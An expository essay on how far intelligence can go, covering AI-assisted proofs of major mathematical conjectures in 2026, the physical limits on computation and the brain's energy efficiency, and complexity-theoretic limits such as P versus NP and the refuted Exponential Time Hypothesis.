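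Mathematicians also strengthened the result quickly. In the theorem, any real zero must be at least $c/\log q$ away from 1, where $q$ measures the size of the rule, and a larger $c$ makes the theorem stronger. Banks proved it with $c = 0.003$ and Guo with $c = 0.01$. By November, *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (Granville, 2026) allowed any $c$ below 1 when $q$ is large enough. Banks, Kerr and Granville all had help from AI systems, so mathematicians alone don't account for the speed.

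A mathematician could apparently have found Kerr's proof 45 years ago, but many able people looked for one and missed it. This is good evidence that a mind could surpass the whole profession, at least at finding proofs. It is not evidence of cognitive closure, because specialists understood the argument within days of seeing it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, you can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The mathematician Noga Alon told Scientific American that "surprisingly, the proof is short". In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*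 (2026). The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, and the model constructed one that doesn't.

People may have missed some of these results because they were trying to prove conjectures that were false. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says that most experts agreed with him and that nobody beat his record for eighty years. An OpenAI model beat it in May 2026, disproving his conjecture. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* says the disproof used tools from a distant field, which few experts on the problem would have been ready to use.

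The same thing happened with a much larger result in October, when OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected any proof to require new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof only needed unnoticed connections between old ones. A mind that knows every specialty has an advantage at finding such connections, and no human can know them all. That supports Towell's argument that a notebook can't fully make up for a small working memory. It is harder to judge from proofs of this kind whether machines are equally far ahead at inventing new concepts.

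### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in terms of chance. If each whole number $x$ had a probability of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, you would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498. Under the hypothesis, this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number you have counted to.

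Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was fast. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that infinitely many points, the zeros of a certain function, all lie on one line. In August mathematicians could prove this for 41.6 per cent of them, and Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. The October result showed that all of them lie in a band around the line. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an internal model to prove the full hypothesis in a more general form. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it.

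It is also 17.4 million lines of code long, according to Aaronson, and more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A mathematician who read one page an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 125 years to read it.

Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three November results by how well people have "digested" them. The two results on the equations of fluid flow have written proofs that people can read, and the Riemann proof ranks last. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) concludes, "Now the work on RH can begin." He argues that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true.

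This makes the Riemann proof a test of Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything. If mathematicians condense it into a few hundred pages of ideas they can use elsewhere, he will have a very good example. If they never do, the proof's length alone might explain why.

### Which tasks the machines have won

Every result so far comes from a task whose answer can be checked. A chess game has a winner, an election forecast can be compared with the outcome, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Developers can train a system on such tasks by rewarding it when it succeeds, so machines should do best on them. Their leads on these tasks therefore don't represent how they compare with people across the full range of human abilities.

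News about AI in mathematics is selective too, because newspapers cover the problems that AI solves. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for its October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and released results on 372 of them. The company counted 63 per cent of those results as full solutions, or roughly 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. We don't know how many of the other problems were harder and how many called for a proof of a false statement.

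The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against the suspicion that AI solves only problems that happen to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem decades in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters didn't expect one until 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would cover a lot of science and engineering. If he is right, mathematics is unlikely to be one of Narayanan and Kapoor's rare exceptions.

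The machines may also have succeeded because more effort went into the problems. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, asks what human mathematicians would have found with the same money and strong incentives. There are few mathematicians, and most also have to teach. If they missed short proofs for lack of time, more people of the same ability would eventually have found them. That is plausible for an obscure problem but much less so for Landau–Siegel zeros, which had attracted some of the best number theorists for about ninety years. Leech and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, which would pay a mathematician for a few days at most.

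We have nothing like a rating or a Lean certificate to measure how well someone chooses a research question, raises a child or governs a city. It can take decades to find out, and people may disagree even then. Machines could be far ahead of humans at these tasks, or far behind, and we would have no such measurement to show it.

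## What physics allows a computer to do

Games and proofs show what machines have achieved so far, but a better machine might always go further. Physics sets upper limits on how fast any computer can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange messages, and a lower limit on how much heat it must give off. These limits apply to brains as well. Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that we can calculate them without knowing how future computers will work, because they follow from a few constants of nature.

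### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer has to give off heat when it throws information away. The laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. Resetting a memory cell to 0 seems to do exactly that, because the cell ends up the same whether it held a 0 or a 1. The difference must therefore survive somewhere outside the cell, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount in 1961:

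$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

where

- $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy;
- $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings, measured from absolute zero;
- $\ln 2$, about 0.69, comes from halving the number of possible states.

At room temperature this Landauer limit is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit, so one joule is enough to erase more than $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits. The limit is proportional to temperature, so in deep space, at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, a computer could erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy.

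John von Neumann had guessed that every logical step dissipates at least this much energy. Landauer showed that this minimum applies only to steps that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input, and the step has no minimum. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so AND loses information.

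A computer can avoid the loss by keeping its inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which don't change. Running the gate again undoes the step. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The machine copies out its answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears the intermediate results without losing information.

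The Landauer limit sets the minimum heat a computer must give off for each bit it erases, but it does not restrict how much the computer can compute. Lloyd notes that noise causes errors and that a machine has to erase information to correct them, so in practice no computer avoids this heat entirely. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones, but no one has yet made a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips.

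### Energy and speed

Even a computer that gave off no heat would need energy to run, and the amount of energy it has limits its speed. In quantum mechanics, a changing system is in a combination of states with different energies. Each state behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to the state's energy. The simplest case is an equal combination of states with energies zero and $2E$, with average energy $E$. One hand stands still while the other turns $2E/h$ times a second, where $h$ is Planck's constant. After half a turn, which takes $h/4E$ seconds, the system is in a state that we can always distinguish from the first by measurement, so the two states can represent 0 and 1.

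Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that no other mixture with the same average energy gets there sooner. The greatest number of such changes per second is therefore

$$\frac{4E}{h} = \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

where $\hbar$ is $h$ divided by $2\pi$. One joule allows about $6 \times 10^{33}$ flips a second between two states, or half as many steps through a long series of different states. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, since ten processors with a tenth of the energy each run at a tenth of the speed. Quantum computers already reach this bound, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), if we count only the energy of the interactions that carry out the logic. Most biological information processing is far slower than the bound, although some of the steps in photosynthesis can reach it.

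Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He argued that a mass $m$ can process at most $mc^2/h$ bits a second, where $c$ is the speed of light. For a kilogram, that is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second. His limit is a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin bound, but his reasoning was weaker. He relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time, which critics said he had misinterpreted. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, describes his treatment as "largely disputed".

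The newer bound also has a gap. Margolus and Levitin limited how often a system can change into a completely different state, and many physicists have assumed that each step of a computation requires such a change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer whose steps don't. Its internal clock is spread over many ticks at once, so its state changes smoothly during the calculation. It passes through only about three completely different states, however many steps the calculation has, and finishes in roughly the minimum time needed to flip a single bit with the same energy. But a longer calculation needs a clock with more parts. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit speed, and that a true limit also depends on how densely a computer can pack its bits and how fast signals can travel between them.

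### Memory and distance

To store ten bits, a memory must have 1,024 states that can be told apart. A small space holds few such states at low energy, because only short waves fit inside it and short waves have high energy. More memory therefore takes more room or more energy. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found the greatest number of bits that a ball of radius $R$ and total energy $E$ can hold:

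$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

The bound for a kilogram of matter in a ball ten centimetres wide is about $10^{42}$ bits. Ordinary matter holds far less, and only a black hole reaches the bound. Continuing to add energy to a fixed space eventually creates a black hole.

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange information. A signal takes at least $2R/c$ to cross a computer of radius $R$, which is a third of a nanosecond for a machine ten centimetres wide. A computer as wide as the Earth's orbit would need about 17 minutes. Such a machine could work on a vast number of problems at once, but it would be very slow at any problem in which each step depends on results from the far side.

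### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop".

1. Its energy is $mc^2$, or $9.0 \times 10^{16}$ joules. Putting this into $2E/\pi\hbar$ gives $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second.
2. To find its memory, he supposes that all the mass has turned into light. The light would fill the litre at a temperature of about 590 million degrees. Its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, is $4E/3T$. Dividing by $k \ln 2$ converts this into $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ bits.
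3. Each bit could then flip about $10^{19}$ times a second, or several billion times while one signal crossed the machine. The computer would have to do nearly all of its work in parallel.

Squeezing the machine would let its parts communicate faster but would reduce its memory. Squeezed far enough, it would become a black hole far smaller than a proton. It could still do $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second, but would hold only $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, about as much as a few hundred large hard drives. It would also evaporate within about $10^{-19}$ seconds, after at most $10^{32}$ operations. Nobody knows whether the answer could be recovered from the radiation it left behind, because that depends on a quantum theory of gravity that physicists don't yet have.

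Nobody could build even the uncompressed version. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and no solid could survive its temperature of 590 million degrees to contain it. Cooling it is just as hopeless. The machine could radiate away its errors fast enough only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then it would give off $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and need to take in energy at the same rate. In less than a nanosecond it would use as much energy as its entire mass contains.

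His estimate for ordinary matter is more plausible. If most of the roughly $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei in a kilogram each stored one bit, and each bit could change $10^{15}$ times a second, the kilogram could do about $10^{40}$ operations a second. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off about $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts of heat, over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So it would have to be almost perfectly reversible, or run far more slowly.

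In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd makes the same calculation for the observable universe. He multiplies the density of matter by the volume that light has had time to cross since the Big Bang, and gets roughly $10^{68}$ joules. Dividing by $\hbar$ gives about $10^{102}$ operations a second, or about $10^{120}$ operations over the age of the universe, on about $10^{90}$ bits. By his generous estimate, all the computers ever built had done no more than about $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations by 2001. Even $10^{120}$ operations would be too few to try every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices.

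Lloyd's total covers only the past, and a universe that lasts longer can do more computing. His orders of magnitude are also rough. Neither point matters much to whether human brains are near the physical limit on computing, because a brain is dozens of orders of magnitude below any of these figures. The Landauer limit gives a much closer comparison.

### What a brain's energy would pay for

A human brain uses about 20 watts at a body temperature of about 310 degrees above absolute zero. If all of that energy went on erasing bits as cheaply as possible, the brain could erase

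$$\frac{20}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.69} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits every second.

Estimates of how much the brain computes are far lower. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that all the learning in a human lifetime takes $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that engineers count to measure AI training. Spread over 30 years, that is about $10^{15}$ a second. They also estimate that an ordinary chip must erase about ten bits per operation. At the minimum energy physics allows for erasing a bit, the brain's energy would be enough for around 700,000 times as many operations.

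The comparison is most useful against very high estimates. Some people think the brain's chemistry is so intricate that a computer would need far more than $10^{22}$ operations a second to match it. The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), thinks they would at least have to explain how the brain gets enough energy for so much computation. They could answer that the brain uses reversible steps, but there is little sign that it does. Michael Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that most signalling in living things loses a lot of energy. Brains depend on the diffusion of molecules, whereas a reversible circuit could send a pulse at nearly the speed of light with little loss of energy.

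We can't work backwards from the brain's energy use to conclude that it performs $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Wolpert expects such estimates to be much too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. The physicist Jess Riedel says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that most of what goes on in a brain, such as keeping its cells alive, produces heat without computing anything. But Wolpert has found that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are very energy-efficient.

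### Is the brain already close to its energy limit?

On these figures, the brain uses roughly a million times more energy than the Landauer limit requires, and Yudkowsky has suggested a gap of about that size. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the gap is only about a factor of ten, given the brain's size. If he is right, engineers will have little room left to improve ordinary chips by the time a machine can match a brain on the same power. He gives three main reasons.

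- **Reliability.** A bit that costs only $kT \ln 2$ is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Cannell calculates that a switch needs about five times that energy to be right 99 per cent of the time, and about fifty times to be as reliable as the switches in a computer.
- **Wiring.** Brains and chips consist mostly of wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pay for passing on a bit. For all the brain's wiring, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
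- **Synapses.** A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like a multiplication, using a flow of charged particles. To be as precise as an 8-bit number, the flow must contain about 100,000 of them. That adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

The same reasoning would explain why brains are slow. A brain made of the same parts but running a thousand times faster would give off about 10,000 watts of heat, and one running as fast as a computer chip would give off about 10 million.

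The blogger DaemonicSigil disputes all three reasons in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Representing a bit reliably takes a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover nearly all of it afterwards. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes at least about 0.3 electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy), while Cannell's method needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

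Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He thinks DaemonicSigil's figure for multiplication leaves out the energy that reliable switches and wires need. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which invited readers to look for mistakes in his argument, found DaemonicSigil's case unconvincing because it relied on exotic machines that Cannell had already excluded.

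Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, then challenged the wiring argument for conventional chips too. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he explains that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a clear signal. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so today's wires waste around a million times more energy than necessary. Engineers could in principle put a tiny voltage booster in front of each transistor, or invent a switch that works at a lower voltage. Byrnes says researchers have tested some of these ideas in the laboratory, though he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

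Byrnes has the stronger argument about wires. The voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole of a short wire, so the wire doesn't copy the bit from tile to tile, and Cannell's minimum energy for each tile has no basis. Cannell's figures may still be a good guide to what engineers can achieve with current technology, but they don't show that anything much better than a brain is physically impossible.

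Even if a brain reached the limit of energy efficiency, we would learn little from that about the ceiling on intelligence, because its algorithms could still be poor. A machine can also use more energy than a brain. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post suggested making more chips, and a one-gigawatt data centre already draws as much power as 50 million brains.

### Limits that AI could actually reach

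Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how much more progress AI developers can make. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as well as more hardware. They leave out laws, costs and other human obstacles, and call the result a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10<sup>13</sup> times | AI training uses far more computation than human learning does, and human learning could itself be much more efficient |
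| Better chips | 10<sup>6</sup> times | Chips do about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, and the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 10<sup>5</sup> times | AI could take 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power could raise the total 3,000 times |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | A further 10<sup>9</sup> times | The Sun gives off about a billion times more energy than people could capture on Earth |

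Software alone would give an increase of $10^{13}$. Adding better chips would bring this to $10^{19}$. Using the Earth's energy would bring it to $10^{24}$, and using all the Sun's energy would bring it to $10^{33}$.

The estimate for chips, a factor of $10^6$, is the best supported, at least for irreversible computers, because it starts from a law of physics. Today's kind of chip could gain only about a factor of 200 of this, which is close to Cannell's view of how much room is left. Reversible computers could exceed the full $10^6$.

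The estimate for software is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6, then still in the future, would take $10^{29}$ operations to train, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning. They then added a factor of between $10^4$ and $10^{12}$ for improvements on human learning, and took the middle of the range. Part of this factor comes from better teaching, since people spend little of their lives studying and much of what they take in is of poor quality. The rest depends on the brain's algorithms being far from the best possible, which Chollet denies. If he is right, most of the gain from better algorithms disappears.

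These factors don't translate directly into capability, especially on tasks where luck decides the result, but the totals show that a shortage of energy or matter won't stop AI at the human level. With all the Sun's power and chips running at the Landauer limit, a civilisation could do about $10^{46}$ operations a second, as many as $10^{31}$ brains doing $10^{15}$ each. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could in theory do tens of thousands of times more.

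Exponential growth would use up even this much room quickly. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it will increase by a factor of $10^{33}$ in 33 years. By then it would have reached the limit of what the solar system can supply, and Ord points out that growth beyond the solar system would be far slower. A civilisation can't spread faster than light, so the volume of space it occupies can grow no faster than the cube of time. After 200 years it would have about eight times as many stars as after 100. To keep multiplying its energy by ten every year, it would need all 200 billion stars in the galaxy within twelve years, and most of them are tens of thousands of light years away. Its parts would also find it hard to think together, because a message to the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive and the reply would take just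 as long.

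## What stays hard or impossible to compute for any mind

Exhaustive search means trying every possible answer. A problem with $n$ yes-or-no unknowns has $2^n$ possible answers, so each extra unknown doubles the work. Suppose the whole observable universe had done nothing since the Big Bang except try answers, one per operation. By Lloyd's estimate it could have performed about $10^{120}$ operations, enough for

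$$n = \frac{120}{\log_{10} 2} \approx 399$$

unknowns. A universe a billion times as powerful would have managed only 30 more.

A mind that has to search exhaustively gains little from better hardware, but a better method can help. Computer scientists often study this with a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has $n$ on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists up to three conditions, such as switch 1 being on, switch 2 being off and switch 3 being on, and at least one of them must hold. Solving the puzzle means finding out whether some setting of the switches obeys all the rules.

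To obey that example rule, a solver needs to consider only three cases: switch 1 is on, switches 1 and 2 are both off, or switch 1 is off and switches 2 and 3 are on. These cases fix one, two and three switches, and repeating this for rule after rule takes about $1.84^n$ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a better version from 1985, the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm, which takes about $1.62^n$ steps. The table gives the largest puzzle that each method could finish in $10^{120}$ steps.

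| Method | Steps | Largest number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $2^n$ | About 400 |
| Three cases per rule | $1.84^n$ | About 450 |
| Monien–Speckenmeyer | $1.62^n$ | About 570 |
| A method that takes $n^3$ steps | $n^3$ | $10^{40}$ |

Nobody knows a method for 3-SAT like the one in the last row. But a fast method exists if every rule mentions only two switches.

### P versus NP

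Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the set of problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the set of problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A Sudoku, for example, can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). The P versus NP question is whether every problem with a fast check also has a fast solution.

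The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. She can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but three billion users can form about $10^{2,229}$ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

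A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including 3-SAT, would give a fast method for all of them. For example, 3-SAT can express the problem of colouring a map in red, green and blue so that no neighbouring countries match. Each country has three switches, one per colour. For each country, a rule requires at least one of its switches to be on. For each pair of neighbours and each colour, another rule requires at least one of their two switches for that colour to be off. Any solution to this 3-SAT puzzle gives a valid colouring. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in this way.

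If P = NP and the fast method was practical, a mind that could recognise a good answer could also find one. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he and his colleagues joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth seven million dollars, because the method could find the other six proofs. If P ≠ NP, there are problems with easily checked answers for which no computer program can solve every case quickly, no matter how intelligent its designer.

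But proving either P = NP or P ≠ NP would not show where the practical ceiling is. If P = NP, a method that counts as fast could still take $n^{100}$ steps, which is $10^{300}$ steps for a problem of length 1,000. If P ≠ NP, every fast method would fail in some cases, but those might be cases nobody cares about.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow thinks mathematicians have no good way to start. A reader named Patrick replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved that conjecture, although the proof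 had to account for every possible arrangement.

Patrick's reply is reasonable, and Fortnow's own forecasts are a reason to doubt his timing. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He admits he didn't imagine it finding the proofs itself within five years.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT might have a method that is only slightly too slow to count as fast. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the much stronger claim that for some fixed number $c$ above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Exhaustive search takes about $2^n$ steps, and the 1985 method takes about $2^{0.69n}$. If the hypothesis is true, cleverer people or machines might lower the exponent further, but never below $cn$.

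A second version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, covers puzzles with longer rules. If it is true, the best possible $c$ approaches 1 as the rules get longer, so exhaustive search is almost the best method. Researchers have used the two hypotheses to derive hundreds of other limits on computation.

Both hypotheses are false. An internal Claude model found a method that refutes them on 16 October 2026, without human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced a refutation by its own model ten days later. Both companies have proofs in Lean. The new methods even count the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. Their running time is roughly

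$$2^{\,C n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Comparing this with $2^{cn}$ shows that the fixed number $c$ has turned into $C \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks as the puzzle grows. With $C = 1$ it is about 0.71 for a million switches, 0.36 for $10^{100}$ switches and 0.16 for $10^{1,000}$. It eventually falls below any fixed number, which is all that a refutation requires.

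Dias and Lima (2026) explain one form of OpenAI's method in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. A puzzle is much easier if it splits into separate parts. If 100 switches form two groups of 50, and no rule involves both groups, a solver can count each group's solutions and multiply the counts. That takes $2 \times 2^{50}$ trials instead of $2^{100}$. Hard puzzles don't split this way, so the method changes the rules until they do, then works back to the original puzzle.

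Their example has three switches and two rules: "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on".

1. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend of $1-T$ parts switch 2 and $T$ parts switch 3. At $T = 0$ the rule hasn't changed.
2. At $T = 1$ the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. The first rule has three solutions and the second has one, which gives $3 \times 1 = 3$.
3. As $T$ changes, the total follows a straight line. Its slope at $T = 1$ is $-2$.
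4. Follow the line back to $T = 0$. The total there is $3 + 2 = 5$, the number of solutions to the original puzzle.

In a large puzzle the line becomes a complicated curve, and the solver needs many measurements to reconstruct it. Most of the difficulty is in making these measurements take less total work than exhaustive search.

### What the refutation changed

The new methods have no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best running time does only exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than $2^{131,071}$ switches and rules. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The version with the blended switches does only exhaustive search until a puzzle has at least $2^{10^{10}}$ switches.

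Anthropic's algorithm could now beat older methods on smaller puzzles than before, but they are still far too large to be practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it with the help of Claude models. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, he reduced the size at which it could beat the best older methods from about $2^{33,858}$ rules to $2^{420}$, or roughly $10^{126}$. He also proved that, for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm built on the same plan could beat the older methods below about $2^{6,000}$ switches. A useful method would therefore need a new idea, not just better tuning.

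Even in theory, the refutation doesn't extend to every hard problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. Translating the problem into 3-SAT needs too many switches, so the best method still takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in problems whose solution must be a connected network. One natural way to ensure connection is to record, for each of the $n$ points, a neighbour that leads towards a chosen centre, but each record takes about $\log n$ switches. The puzzle then has about $n \log n$ switches, and the extra factor of $\log n$ more than cancels the gain.

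Most of the limits that researchers had derived from the hypothesis also survive in a slightly weaker form. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a more cautious Satisfiability Hypothesis, which allows exponents a little smaller than $n$ but not as small as $n^{0.99}$ or $n$ to any other power below 1. The new running time is compatible with it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rebuild many of the old results on this hypothesis with only a tiny loss.

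Still, for 27 years many experts treated a wrong guess as a limit on every possible mind. Other guesses of the same kind failed that month, including one about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers, and researchers widely believed that no method could lower the exponent. Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered it to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. If both methods have the same constant factor, hers would be twice as fast as the older one only for lists of about $10^{376}$ numbers.

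In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed the 3SUM conjecture. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and he thought none existed. The same reasons support P ≠ NP, so its supporters should be somewhat less confident than before. But P ≠ NP has better support, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP, while a faster method for 3SUM had no comparable consequence. P ≠ NP is also a much weaker claim than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and nothing found in October comes close to refuting it.

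### Two proofs of hardness

AI models have also proved that some things are hard. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two ways to turn a square grid of numbers into one number. For a grid with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For a larger grid, both formulas add up every product that takes one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A grid of 20 rows has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. The minus signs cause so much cancellation that a computer can find that grid's determinant in a few thousand steps. No such shortcut is known for the permanent, and the best known methods take around $2^n$ steps for $n$ rows.

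Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains a proof by Anthropic's model that any method for computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix using only addition and multiplication needs at least about $2^{k(\log n)^{4/3}}$ steps, where $k$ is some constant. As $n$ grows, this eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$, so no mind can find a fast method of this kind.

The theorem doesn't exclude programs that use operations other than addition and multiplication, such as examining the individual digits of the numbers. Fortnow warns that recipes limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary programs. The proven minimum is also far below the $2^n$ steps that the best known methods take. If $k$ were 1, a grid of 1,000 rows would need at least about three million steps, which a phone could do in a moment. Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis,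 the theorem settles what happens as problems grow without end and has little bearing on problems of ordinary size.

The theorem that VP ≠ VNP affected opinions about P versus NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, and that VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. Basu and Sabin report that a day later he wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow had seen the same theorem and still called the question far out of reach.

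The other proof concerns approximate answers. In a "unique game", many people each choose a colour, and some pairs are linked. Each link matches every colour one person might choose with exactly one colour for the other. If some set of choices satisfies every link, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one person and following the links to everyone else. If the best choices satisfy only 99 per cent of the links, this method soon leads to contradictions. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colours, satisfying even 1 per cent of the links is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

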